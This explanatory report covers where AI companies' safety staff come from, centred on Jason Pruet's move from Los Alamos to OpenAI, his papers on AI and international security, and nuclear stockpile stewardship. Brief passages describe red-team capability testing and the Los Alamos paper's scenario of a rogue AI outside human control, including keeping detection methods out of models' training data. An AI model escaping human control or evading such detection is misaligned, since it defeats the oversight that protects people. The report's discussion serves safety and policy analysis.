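# Physicists, weapons-laboratory veterans and intelligence analysts in AI companies' safety work: where they come from and what they contribute

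## The teams and the professions they recruit from

Companies that build large AI models employ people to find out how those models could cause harm and to prevent it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have several teams for this. Many of the staff trained in computer science, but others spent years in physics departments, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, intelligence agencies, or the centres that run the largest scientific computers. Whether the earlier career made them better at the new work depends a good deal on the job, since "safety" at an AI company covers at least five kinds of work that have little in common day to day.

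### What the teams do

Model alignment is the technical work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, and it consists largely of experiments. In its job notice *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI describes someone who takes a vague question about a model's behaviour, turns it into a hypothesis, builds a test or an intervention, runs it and decides what the evidence supports. The listed tasks include looking for laws that relate alignment to the computing and data behind a model, or to an adversary's resources. They also include "scalable oversight", which means finding ways for people to supervise a model whose work has become too long or too complicated to check by hand. In *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a notice for a neighbouring team, OpenAI asks for publishable results and for techniques that go into the models it releases.

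Risk testing addresses a different worry, that a model may do what its user wants when the user wants to make a pathogen. OpenAI calls its work on severe risks Preparedness. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team; red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Heaton (2025) explains in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* that the team first writes a threat model, an account of how a model could cause a catastrophe and what abilities it would need. Its members then build tests for those abilities, run them on current models, try to predict when the missing abilities will appear, and prepare safe demonstrations for outside experts. The tests have to bring out everything a model can do, because a poorly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

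Test results help companies decide whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, which leaves much to judgment. Testers also publish some of their findings. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* reported that the company's models were nearing, and sometimes passing, undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in parts of biology, but still fell short of what Anthropic would count as a substantially higher risk to national security. By August 2026, OpenAI had slowed work on a model whose cyber abilities had reached the company's "critical" threshold, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The article is about a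 reported break-up of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies took place.

Misuse monitoring deals with real users where risk testing deals with imagined ones. In Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards*, a notice for a post that concentrates on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion), the investigator analyses large amounts of data, looks for signs of abuse, profiles the people behind it and writes reports on their methods. Some of the products are signals that help to catch the next attempt, and some are documents that an intelligence officer would recognise at once. Anthropic recruits for the same sort of work on hacking in Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator*. Perhaps the hardest calls concern weapons. In Anthropic's *Threat Intel Manager, CBRN-E & Advanced Weapons* (2026), a notice known from a jobs site's copy, the company looks for a manager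 who can tell whether a user is curious, doing legitimate research or trying to build a weapon. (The abbreviation stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive.)

Mission alignment is OpenAI's name for work on whether the company's conduct and technology serve its stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It is distinct from model alignment, and AGI here means roughly a system that could do most economically valuable work. Joshua Achiam led the mission alignment team until OpenAI dissolved it in early 2026. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Achiam, by then the company's chief futurist, listed his main topics: how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it better, and which new classes of risk current safety frameworks might not cover. He described a good week as one of reading,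 talking to experts and policymakers, writing explainers, and arguing for the public interest in internal discussions, none of which requires training a model.

Some press reports confuse OpenAI's mission alignment team with its separate Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the original story, correctly reported that OpenAI had created the team to promote its mission. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, later reported that the team's job was to keep the company's models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". OpenAI's job notice describes the Alignment team in almost exactly those words. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had shut down its research on making models behave, which would be a much larger change than reassigning seven people. The same confusion can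 misrepresent a physicist's career, since joining the mission alignment team did not mean working on the technical problem of aligning models.

National-security policy staff work on what AI means for states and on the company's dealings with them. They mostly produce arguments. For example, in Achiam's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a company newsletter, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, presents a paper that Achiam wrote with several colleagues. She says its claim is that forecasts of AI's effect on security differ so widely that the disagreement is itself a danger, since it gives states more room to miscalculate. Baker adds that AI can already do much more than institutions use it for, and that if this gap closes quickly, strategic balances may shift faster than planners expect. It is hard to say how such a paper could be tested.

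The boundaries between these teams are loose. Heaton places the Frontier Red Team inside both the policy and the research organisations at Anthropic, and Anthropic describes the team's blog as research on what advanced models mean for national security. OpenAI has added a Strategic Futures team. Ball (2026) writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the team asks how to restructure free society so as to preserve individual rights, a question far removed from any laboratory work.

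### Where the recruits come from

The companies recruit different kinds of people for different teams. For alignment research, OpenAI lists computer science, computational science, data science and cognitive science "or similar fields". For its *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* role, it seeks deep experience in threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, and names national security as one field where candidates might have gained it. Anthropic argued for such hires in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which said that national-security communities have a wealth of expertise that could help build threat models and tests. A former intelligence analyst is therefore a natural candidate for risk testing or misuse monitoring, but an unusual one for alignment research.

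A research physicist usually spends five years or more on a doctorate, then takes a run of short contracts before any permanent post. Physicists learn to reduce a messy system to a few quantities, predict how they should relate, measure them, and then find out why the measurement might be wrong. They separate random error, which shrinks with more data, from systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated detector, which does not. In some fields they work in collaborations of thousands around a single machine. Anthropic appeals to both this experience of measurement and this experience of large-scale collaboration when it tells applicants that AI research is an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science, and that the work with the highest impact will be "big science". This recruiting message leaves out the difficulty that AI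 companies keep replacing the models being studied, whereas electrons stay the same from one experiment to the next.

Weapons-laboratory scientists work at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore or Sandia. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, with its main sites in Albuquerque and Livermore, engineers most of the other parts, including the electronics. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, oversees all three, but contractors run them and employ the staff. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, these scientists have had to vouch for the weapons without test explosions. At a meeting covered in *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024), Los Alamos director Thom Mason explained that when inspection of the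 stockpile turns up a problem, they go back to experiments and supercomputers to understand it. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said there that the whole point was to find surprises, which makes the work hard to justify to its funders.

According to Ambrose, Mason also said that new hires, whether plasma physicists or electricians, arrive without fully knowing the laboratory's "quirks and peculiarities" and have to learn them on the job. Some of what a veteran knows must therefore apply to little besides weapons. Ambrose also reported that Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, said a downturn in the technology industry had eased the competition for skilled workers in the Bay Area, so the laboratories and the technology companies were already competing for some of the same people. The known moves into AI safety are very few compared with normal turnover at Los Alamos, which Mason put at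 about 800 people a year.

An intelligence analyst reads material that others collect, such as intercepted messages, satellite pictures, informants' reports and newspapers, and writes assessments for officials who must make decisions soon. The sources are incomplete, and some are deliberately misleading. A good analyst asks who is speaking and what that person could have known, considers competing explanations, and states how likely a conclusion is and how much confidence it deserves. Written standards at US intelligence agencies require this. Analysts often never learn whether they were right, so long experience does not guarantee good calibration. Misuse investigators do the most similar work at an AI company. They also face adversaries who hide, but they can search the company's own records, while an agency analyst might have only a fragment of the evidence.

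Supercomputing specialists make thousands of processors work on one problem. They divide the calculation, move data between processors without leaving most of them idle, and save the state of the run often enough that a failed part does not wipe out a week's work. At the weapons laboratories they also help check that a simulation solves its equations correctly (verification) and that those equations describe reality (validation). Training a large AI model poses many of the same engineering problems, so of the four professions, this one's skills may transfer most directly to AI companies. However, those skills apply to building and running models, and only indirectly to making them safe.

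Many people in these trades hold a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information at a given level. The usual American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Department of Energy, which guards weapon-design secrets, grants its own L and Q clearances, and a Q corresponds roughly to Top Secret. An agency or contractor has to sponsor the candidate, and investigators then check debts, foreign contacts and criminal record, among other things. Even with a clearance, people see only what their job requires. After they leave, they must still keep the secrets, but they lose access unless a new employer has a reason to sponsor them again. Anthropic's job notice for the weapons-misuse manager lists an active Top Secret clearance among the preferred qualifications. A company can therefore hire a government veteran for their skills, their access to classified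 information, or both, and a biography seldom shows which counted.

### How to tell whether a skill carried over

Four questions help to separate a contribution from an impressive career:

1. What did the person, or the method, do before?
2. What does the AI task need?
3. What output can an outsider trace to that person or method?
4. Could someone without the background have produced it?

The first two questions concern resemblance, which is easy to find because almost any job that involves uncertainty and high stakes can look like AI safety if the comparison is loose enough. The third requires concrete evidence of a contribution: a paper with a named author, a test, a decision that changed, or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless). Some teams can produce this evidence more easily than others. Alignment researchers sign papers, while a policy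 adviser who talks an executive out of a bad idea may leave no record, so missing evidence should count for less against the adviser.

Most claims are hardest to support on the fourth question. Employers' distinctions between required and preferred qualifications help somewhat in answering it. For the weapons-misuse post, Anthropic will accept an intelligence analyst, a policy expert or a researcher, provided that the person has deep knowledge of biosecurity, chemical defence, non-proliferation or a related field. It prefers, but does not require, experience inside the intelligence community or a defence organisation. The company evidently regards knowledge of weapons as indispensable and a government career as one way of getting it. The experimental routine in OpenAI's alignment notice, however, would suit a physicist or an experimental psychologist equally well, so a physicist's success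 in the job would not show that training in physics was the reason.

Access should be treated separately from skill. If a project needed someone with a Q clearance, and any competent person who held one would have done, then that person's background was necessary even though no skill carried over from it.

### Limits of the evidence

Public head counts of safety staff do not always show where people trained. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A count by background would need a rule for classifying people who trained in more than one field. Achiam, for example, has a bachelor's degree in physics and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science, and could be counted under physics or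 under engineering and computer science. Job notices describe the people a company hoped to attract, so they do not show whom it hired.

Most of the biographies come from their subjects or their subjects' employers. Jason Pruet, the subject of the next section, was introduced in OpenAI's newsletter by Achiam, a close colleague. Achiam's single sentence described him as a physicist with a career in the national laboratories and as a civil servant in the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. The description is plausible, but it places Pruet in three of the source professions and mentions no work that a reader could look up.

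Evidence about these careers is limited because classification covers much of what people did at the laboratories and agencies, and commercial confidentiality covers much of what they do now. Staff may also have grown more guarded. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns or for speaking out. The three also described their own careers in machine-learning research, at the UK's AI Security Institute and at the testing organisation Apollo Research. They mentioned no weapons laboratory or intelligence agency. Three people are too few to generalise from, but their careers are a reminder that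 people from outside the four professions do a good deal of AI safety work, including some of the most sensitive.

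## Jason Pruet: from Los Alamos to OpenAI's mission alignment team

Jason Pruet trained as an astrophysicist, spent about two decades in and around the American nuclear-weapons programme, and joined OpenAI in 2025. His case is easier to examine than most because he co-authored two long papers on AI and national security within three months of each other, one with colleagues from Los Alamos and the other with colleagues from OpenAI.

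### Career

Pruet did his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, on gamma-ray bursts, extremely bright explosions in distant galaxies, and the nuclear reactions inside them. According to his self-published profile, *Jason Pruet*, he then went to Livermore on a grant for supernova research and came to lead its computational nuclear physics group. Physicists often make this move because exploding stars and nuclear weapons require similar calculations of reactions in very hot, dense matter. He lists work at Livermore on the stockpile, on detecting nuclear material, and on tracing where such material came from, known as forensic attribution.

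In 2011, again by his own account, he left for the NNSA in Washington, where he managed research programmes. He later headed an intelligence branch that examined foreign weapons programmes. *Dr. Jason Pruet*, a short biography from his time at Los Alamos, also lists that post, along with another as director of the NNSA's Office of Engineering. After nearly a decade in Washington, he moved to Los Alamos, where he led the laboratory's weapons-simulation programme, Advanced Simulation and Computing, and then became the first director of its National Security AI Office.

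Pruet's work in the AI office is better documented than the intelligence branch's assessments, which are presumably classified. In *Can a single AI model advance any field of science?*, Lawrence (2025), a statistician, recalls that Pruet emailed in late 2024 to arrange a discussion about who should lead the laboratory's coming investment in AI. Lawrence got the job, with a team of more than 100 data scientists. Los Alamos National Laboratory also described Pruet as building partnerships with universities and technology companies, including OpenAI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he spoke for the laboratory when it announced that it would run OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, so he knew the company as a partner before it employed him. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still listed the office as the coordinator of its AI work in August 2026, after he had left. This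 record is good evidence that he could get a large institution to take up AI, but weaker evidence about safety, which was only part of the office's job.

### What he thought before the move

Los Alamos published an interview with Pruet, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), in March 2025. Five years earlier he had regarded AI as one more valuable tool, and at one time he would not have argued for government investment on the current scale. Results from large models in mathematics, biological design and physics simulation changed his mind. By 2025 he thought that AI was changing how scientists approach problems in general, and that the open question was how quickly to adopt it. He told Dickman that this made him feel "like we're behind."

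He was much less sure where the technology was heading. He said nobody could predict what would happen if a developer used ten times more computing power. This is compatible with scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to measurements, for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. They can be used to forecast the average error, but not which new abilities will come with it, and security planners need to know about those abilities. Pruet also cited the view of a colleague, Juston Moore, that the first nation to understand AI models scientifically would gain a great strategic advantage.

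Pruet gave a mixed answer on whether the world was in an arms race. He thought AI was increasingly likely to give nations strategic and perhaps decisive advantages, and pointed out that China had launched a national AI strategy within months of DeepMind's AlphaGo beating the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go in May 2017. Yet he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with the traditional arms-race frame. Many people he respected saw enormous risks for humanity, China's leaders had reportedly come to a similar view, and managing those risks might require new kinds of international agreement.

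Pruet based his policy proposal on the history of his own laboratory. After the Second World War, Vannevar Bush, who had helped to set up the Manhattan Project, argued for permanent government support of science. Los Alamos needed research on energetic particles, which required giant machines that no university could afford. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for facilities such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and universities supplied much of the science. Pruet wanted the government to do the same for AI. He said a typical university had 50 or 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while Venado had 2,500.

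Pruet said in the interview that partnership with industry was the government's only possible path because companies were so far ahead, but he warned that leaving the machines to them could produce "a very different country". Within the year he was working for OpenAI. The move was consistent with his support for partnership, but it put him on the industry side of an arrangement that he wanted to rebalance in favour of the public.

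### The team and the chief futurist's office

Platformer reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day that the chief technical officer, Mira Murati, announced her departure. Pruet joined in 2025, according to his own profile. The team was small and had little formal power, far short of the authority to hold back a model. OpenAI describes it in Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* as "a support function" to help employees and the public understand the company's mission and the impact of AI.

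After OpenAI dissolved the team, Pruet stayed with Achiam, who became chief futurist in February 2026. Pruet was the only colleague Achiam named in the new office. Achiam announced that one of its two themes would be the unexpected ways AI might interact with world events and other sciences. The other was "test time compute", which means letting a model work longer on a question to get a better answer. Achiam thought this simple idea had surprising consequences for markets and contests between nations.

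In a discussion that OpenAI posted later that month, Achiam said he hoped he and Pruet would publish a piece about every two weeks, each exploring one social, economic, security or scientific idea in depth. No such series seems to have appeared. In July 2026 Achiam announced that he was leaving after nearly nine years, and OpenAI did not say who would replace him or whether the position would continue, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Pruet's role since then is not public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described Achiam's exit as one of a series of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. OpenAI's newer Strategic Futures team started its own blog in August, and Ball did not mention the chief futurist's office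 when launching it.

Achiam therefore led the office for about five months. Its most substantial known product is a paper dated 6 February 2026, a few days before the office became public.

### The OpenAI paper

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, try to identify the technical facts about AI that governments most need and lack. Pruet is the first of four authors, although OpenAI's newsletter called the work "Josh's paper". They start from the view that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Their main example is the marine chronometer, a clock built for commercial navigation that let ships work out their longitude. European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them.

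The authors interviewed senior people in national security and a few experts on economics, and thank 18 of them by name. Five came from the nuclear-weapons establishment: the director of Los Alamos and two of his deputies, a senior director at Sandia, and a former head of the NNSA's weapons programmes. Others included H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND. None of the 18 claimed to know how things would turn out. Many worried more about whether armed forces could absorb the technology than about the technology itself. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

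These conversations are useful evidence of what a well-connected group of Americans thought, but they are not a survey. The authors do not explain how they chose the 18 interviewees or what they asked them, and one interviewee was OpenAI's own chief economist. The authors name nobody from a foreign government, which is a gap in a paper about relations between nations.

The paper's core is a list of twelve open technical questions, grouped into three "pathways" by which AI could change international relations.

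| Pathway | Open technical questions | Why governments would care |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | When and how will AI speed up militarily important science? How far will it lower the cost of cyber, chemical and biological threats? What would let it surpass people at strategy and negotiation? | Present defence plans may stop working, and the balance between attack and defence may shift |
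| Resources behind national power | Will computing become a decisive resource? How far will the computing available to run models shape growth and military advantage? How much computing and research do key abilities need? How will costs change? | Some countries may be unable to keep up, and rivals may feel pressure to race or to strike first |
| Understanding of rivals | Can AI infer secrets from information that is not secret? How well can it find good options in mixed and deceptive data? How far will it shorten decisions? Could major discoveries happen unseen in a data centre? How well can it forecast and shape behaviour? | Secrecy may weaken, and surprise and miscalculation may become more likely |

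The paper examines one question from each pathway at length and illustrates the first with submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040, reaching the level it would otherwise have reached in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles into the 2080s. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be about fifty years beyond the level planners had expected at the end of the class's service.

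This matters because the missiles deter an attack only if the attacker cannot find the boats that carry them. The paper describes one way AI could make the boats easier to find. Superconductors can sense the tiny magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Success would make large networks of detectors more practical, although the authors knew of no confirmed breakthrough when they wrote the paper.

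The arithmetic is correct, but the example depends almost entirely on the factor of ten, which is an assumption. Even with faster research, an adversary would still have to manufacture the detectors, test them at sea and spread them over a large area of ocean, and its procurement can be slow too. The example also leaves out that faster research would presumably help the people who hide submarines. It still supports a more modest point, that planners approve a submarine based on a guess about the next sixty years of science, and AI makes that guess much less reliable.

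The paper found very few attempts to measure how much AI speeds up science and called urgently for large, careful studies. It contrasts a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, that AI might slow science by squeezing better predictions out of wrong theories, with the Microsoft chief executive's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials research into 25. That goal does not rest on a measurement. Comparing budgets does not help much more. The paper notes that American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Defense Department was to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. It infers that governments will gain a means of speeding up science from an effort comparable to their own defence research, but money spent on serving chatbots does not produce an equal amount of military science.

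#### Gradual gains, abrupt gains and striking first

The second question is how an advantage in computing becomes an advantage in power. The paper uses computing as a yardstick partly because it grows fairly steadily, so a computing threshold implies a rough date. It cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Training runs would reach that size in five or six years if they keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the rate in another Epoch study that the paper cites.

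The paper then describes two nations. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. The second nation has a motive to attack only if it expects to lose more by waiting than by attacking, including from retaliation. If AI abilities improve gradually as computing grows, it loses little by waiting, and an attack makes no sense. If they jump, so that a small lead becomes decisive, it could lose everything by waiting. The paper adds an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity and ordinary elsewhere.

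They also give a reason to expect jumps, at least in military planning. Some operations contain traps, moves that look attractive but turn out badly several steps later. A trap that closes after eight steps catches an opponent who can reliably plan five steps ahead, and a planner who can see ten steps ahead can set it safely. More computing doesn't help until one side can plan past the eighth step, and then a whole class of operations becomes possible at once. Achiam used the same idea in the discussion OpenAI posted, saying that a chess program that looks ten moves ahead would probably always beat one that looks five ahead. He added that a nation that pulls too far ahead in computing may frighten the others.

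Chess suits this argument unusually well because both players see the whole board and the rules never change. In a war, commanders do not know where all the enemy's forces are, and an error at the second step can make a plan for the tenth worthless. Pruet and colleagues allow for this by defining a planning horizon as the number of steps a system can evaluate reliably despite noise and limited time. They do not measure that horizon for any AI system, so it remains unclear how much it grows with computing power.

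The paper argues that reducing uncertainty will help to keep the peace, but in its own model that depends on what the research finds. Proof that gains come gradually would calm the weaker nation, while proof that they come abruptly would give it a better reason to strike than it had before. In discussing intelligence about rivals, the paper concedes that better understanding can encourage adventurism, but it does not apply this point to the research it recommends.

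They propose two measures for governments to track. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can sustain AI model output of a given quality, counted, for example, in tokens (the word fragments models produce). Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time between a government's decision to take over computing for a national purpose and that capacity being ready. The second measure is more original. A country with many chips scattered among private companies might still lose in a crisis to one that has fewer but can direct them within days.

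Neither measure is ready for use. The phrase "a given quality" requires an agreed test of quality, and models change faster than such tests do. Companies keep their capacity confidential, and a rival's figures would be even harder to obtain. The authors ask whether important discoveries could happen in a data centre that no outsider can observe. They estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs for AI, but they do not calculate either measure for any country. One practice run, in which an agency requested computing and timed the response, would have shown whether the latency measure works.

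#### Secrets

The third question is whether AI will shorten how long secrets last. The paper separates social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world. Leaks and spies expose social secrets, but AI might also come close to uncovering them by drawing inferences from people's behaviour. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, feared that enemies would locate American forces from patterns in how those forces operate. Anyone clever enough can discover a technological secret independently. Britain's signals-intelligence agency, for example, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outsiders worked it out for themselves.

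Weapon designs depend on secrets of this second kind, and the United States intends to keep some of them forever. If a model could rediscover a trick of weapons physics from open textbooks, guarding the blueprints would no longer be enough. The paper notes that tests of existing models would come too late to give useful warning, so governments need a way to forecast this ability, but it does not suggest one. A first step would be to give models only open literature and see which classified results they reach, though only people with the right clearance could check the answers.

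### The Los Alamos paper

Three months earlier Pruet had been the last author of a blunter paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), which argues that the United States cannot preserve its security on its present course. By his own account he had already joined OpenAI, but the title page lists him only as a guest scientist at Los Alamos. Much of the work probably predates his move, since the authors consulted many of their online references on 17 June 2025. Los Alamos paid for the work, partly through the office Pruet had directed.

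Unlike the later paper, this one tries to quantify how far AI has already upset forecasts. For three fields, it estimates when an analyst working from the old rate of progress would have expected the results that AI delivered.

- In protein folding, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace it would have reached the level of DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2070s.
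- The weather model FourCastNet runs up to 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. That is between 15 and 16 doublings, so computers that double in speed every 18 months would have needed about 23 years, or until 2045, to match it.
- In materials, researchers had been finding about 2,500 stable new structures a year. An AI system proposed nearly 400,000, or 160 years' worth.

The figures are striking, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the authors picked the three fields after AI had succeeded in them, so the examples cannot show how much AI speeds up science on average, and they are weak evidence about submarine detection in particular. The third comparison also counts structures that a computer predicts to be stable, most of which nobody has yet made.

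The authors' economic argument is more general. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each on $20,000 a month, who produce one promising idea for breaking a code each year, at a cost of roughly a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At about 30 cents an attempt, the agents are the better buy even if each of their ideas is three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' one. The authors call this "scientific strip-mining" and acknowledge that it works only where checking an answer is cheap. It also assumes that the attempts differ from one another, since a thousand ideas with the same blind spot are worth little more than one.

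Generous and colleagues differ most sharply from the OpenAI paper in their recommendations. They want an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility at the national laboratories where agents would search for new threats before adversaries find them. They list four ways deterrence could fail: a breakthrough could stop the United States from hitting back, it could become impossible to tell who had attacked, crises could escalate in unfamiliar ways, or the attacker could be an AI outside human control that would not be deterred by the threat of retaliation. For that last case, they recommend studying rogue AI on a machine with no connection to other networks, keeping the methods for detecting it out of models' training data, and preparing teams and equipment in advance.

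The OpenAI paper contains no such plan. It mentions loss of control over AI only when summarising other people's work, avoids predictions, and mostly calls for research. Its four authors, at a company that sells AI, may have been more cautious than the three writing for a weapons laboratory, or they may have set themselves a different task. The earlier authors may also have been too confident. They call it a "reasonable guess" that adversaries are using AI, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology every week, but they give no evidence.

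Each paper also recommends what its sponsor could supply. The Los Alamos paper calls for a new facility and a new organisation inside the national laboratories. The OpenAI paper recommends that governments rely on technical information from AI companies and track their computing capacity. This doesn't make either recommendation wrong, but readers should look for support from people with less to gain.

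### What came from the earlier career

Pruet is the only person who wrote both papers, which helps to separate his contribution from his colleagues'. Both papers include the Columbia-class submarines, Microsoft's 250 years of chemistry and a comparison with the first years of the nuclear age, and he probably brought these to the OpenAI paper. The submarine example in particular reflects a habit of the weapons programme, where people, unlike most people in software, must ask whether a system will still work decades after its designers have retired.

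The pages on secrecy also look like the work of someone who has handled classified information, and the Los Alamos paper approaches warning as an intelligence officer would. It says that warning about a whole class of threats is often easier than working out how an enemy would build a particular one, so it examines the conditions that make many threats possible. The twelve questions in the OpenAI paper serve a similar purpose by showing readers which facts to watch for.

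The argument about striking first is less distinctive. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that Pruet and colleagues cite, had already argued that rivals would not tolerate one state's bid for dominance through AI. None of those three came from a weapons laboratory. The interviews may owe as much to access as to skill. The three most senior interviewees were from Los Alamos, where Pruet had worked, and his name may well have helped secure the meetings, but OpenAI already had an agreement with the laboratory and might have got them without him.

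The paper has drawn few published responses, and they are mostly friendly. Laird (2026), in a commentary that borrows the paper's title, *AI and International Security*, says that it may become a landmark. He adds his own worries that governments will not control the timing or priorities of AI that private companies develop, and that alliances may strain if only a few members can build the best systems. He also mistakes OpenAI's chief economist, an interviewee, for one of the authors. No detailed critical review seems to have appeared.

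The paper is hard to connect to anything OpenAI did afterwards. The company has not publicly tied a release decision, test or safeguard to it. The closest link is a 2026 letter in which OpenAI urged the American government to have "strategic compute" in place before a need arises, and gave Los Alamos's use of Venado as the model. This is very nearly the problem that Compute Mobilization Latency would measure. However, OpenAI (2025) had already suggested an "American AI Leadership Reserve" of computing in June 2025, eight months before the paper. Pruet joined sometime in 2025 and could have contributed to either proposal, but nothing public shows that he did.

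## Stockpile stewardship: certifying weapons without test explosions

Pruet held several posts in stockpile stewardship, the American programme that judges whether nuclear weapons remain safe and reliable without exploding any. AI companies face a similar problem because they have to vouch for a model before millions of people use it, but cannot stage a real biological attack to see whether the model would help. The weapons laboratories have worked on their problem for more than thirty years, and outside committees have examined the results, so the weaknesses of their methods are unusually well known.

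### The problem since 1992

During the Cold War, a weapon designer who doubted a calculation could check it by exploding a device under the Nevada desert. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls nuclear tests the ultimate validation of the designs, the computer codes and the designers' judgment. The United States carried out just over a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992.

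The weapons have kept ageing since then. Plutonium's own radioactivity slowly damages it, explosives and plastics change chemically, and electronics wear out. Most of the stockpile is past its original design lifetime, according to GAO's *NNSA Should Evaluate the Role of the Enhanced Surveillance Program*, a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. Replacing a worn part doesn't fully restore the tested weapon, because the new part may differ slightly in material or manufacture. The weapons therefore differ more each year from the ones that designers tested.

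At first the laboratories could rely on their staff's recent experience of testing. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its early assessment letters, in the mid-1990s, ran to only a few pages and drew heavily on that experience. The people who have it have been retiring. In 2015 the National Academies expected that by about 2025 no staff would remain who had both designed nuclear weapons and taken part in test explosions.

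### From inspection to the President's desk

The yearly work starts with surveillance, in which technicians take a few weapons out of the stockpile, dismantle them, and look for cracks, corrosion and parts that no longer perform as they should. In 2007 the NNSA, which had a growing backlog of these tests, announced that it would rely more on models that predict ageing so that it could dismantle fewer weapons. That was cheaper, but a model can only predict the kinds of ageing its builders thought of.

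A plutonium pit is the core of a nuclear weapon's first stage. JASON (2026), a report by a group of independent scientists who advise the government, defines a pit's lifetime as the time until ageing causes an unacceptable loss of performance margin. Lifetimes differ between weapons because a weapon with plenty of margin can tolerate changes in the metal that would disqualify one with less.

Experiments show how the ageing parts behave. In a subcritical experiment, for example, scientists use chemical explosives to shock plutonium in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. This shows how the metal responds, but not whether the whole weapon would work. Sandia can test its electronics and other non-nuclear parts directly. The National Academies found that Los Alamos and Livermore depend on vigorous peer review partly because they cannot test the nuclear explosive directly.

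Simulation then has to connect these partial results. In 2007 and 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which carried out studies for the National Academies, examined how well it does so and published its findings in *Use of the QMU Methodology*. The committee found that the codes omitted some physical processes and treated others crudely. Even the largest computers could not run the best available physics at fine enough resolution. Where scientists lacked a detailed understanding, they used four "knobs", numbers they could adjust until a simulation matched important features of past underground tests. The committee called these knobs, together, the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

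The knobs make it harder to check the simulations. The committee found that the laboratories did not in practice estimate the error from dividing space and time into finite steps, as verification requires. To validate their codes, the laboratories compared them with old test data, but only after setting the knobs to fit some of those data. Two errors can cancel in such a comparison. An overly coarse grid and a poor turbulence model might together give the right yield for a weapon tested in 1985, but the wrong one for the same weapon with forty-year-old parts. The committee knew of no formula for deciding whether a new problem is close enough to the old ones, so experts have to judge.

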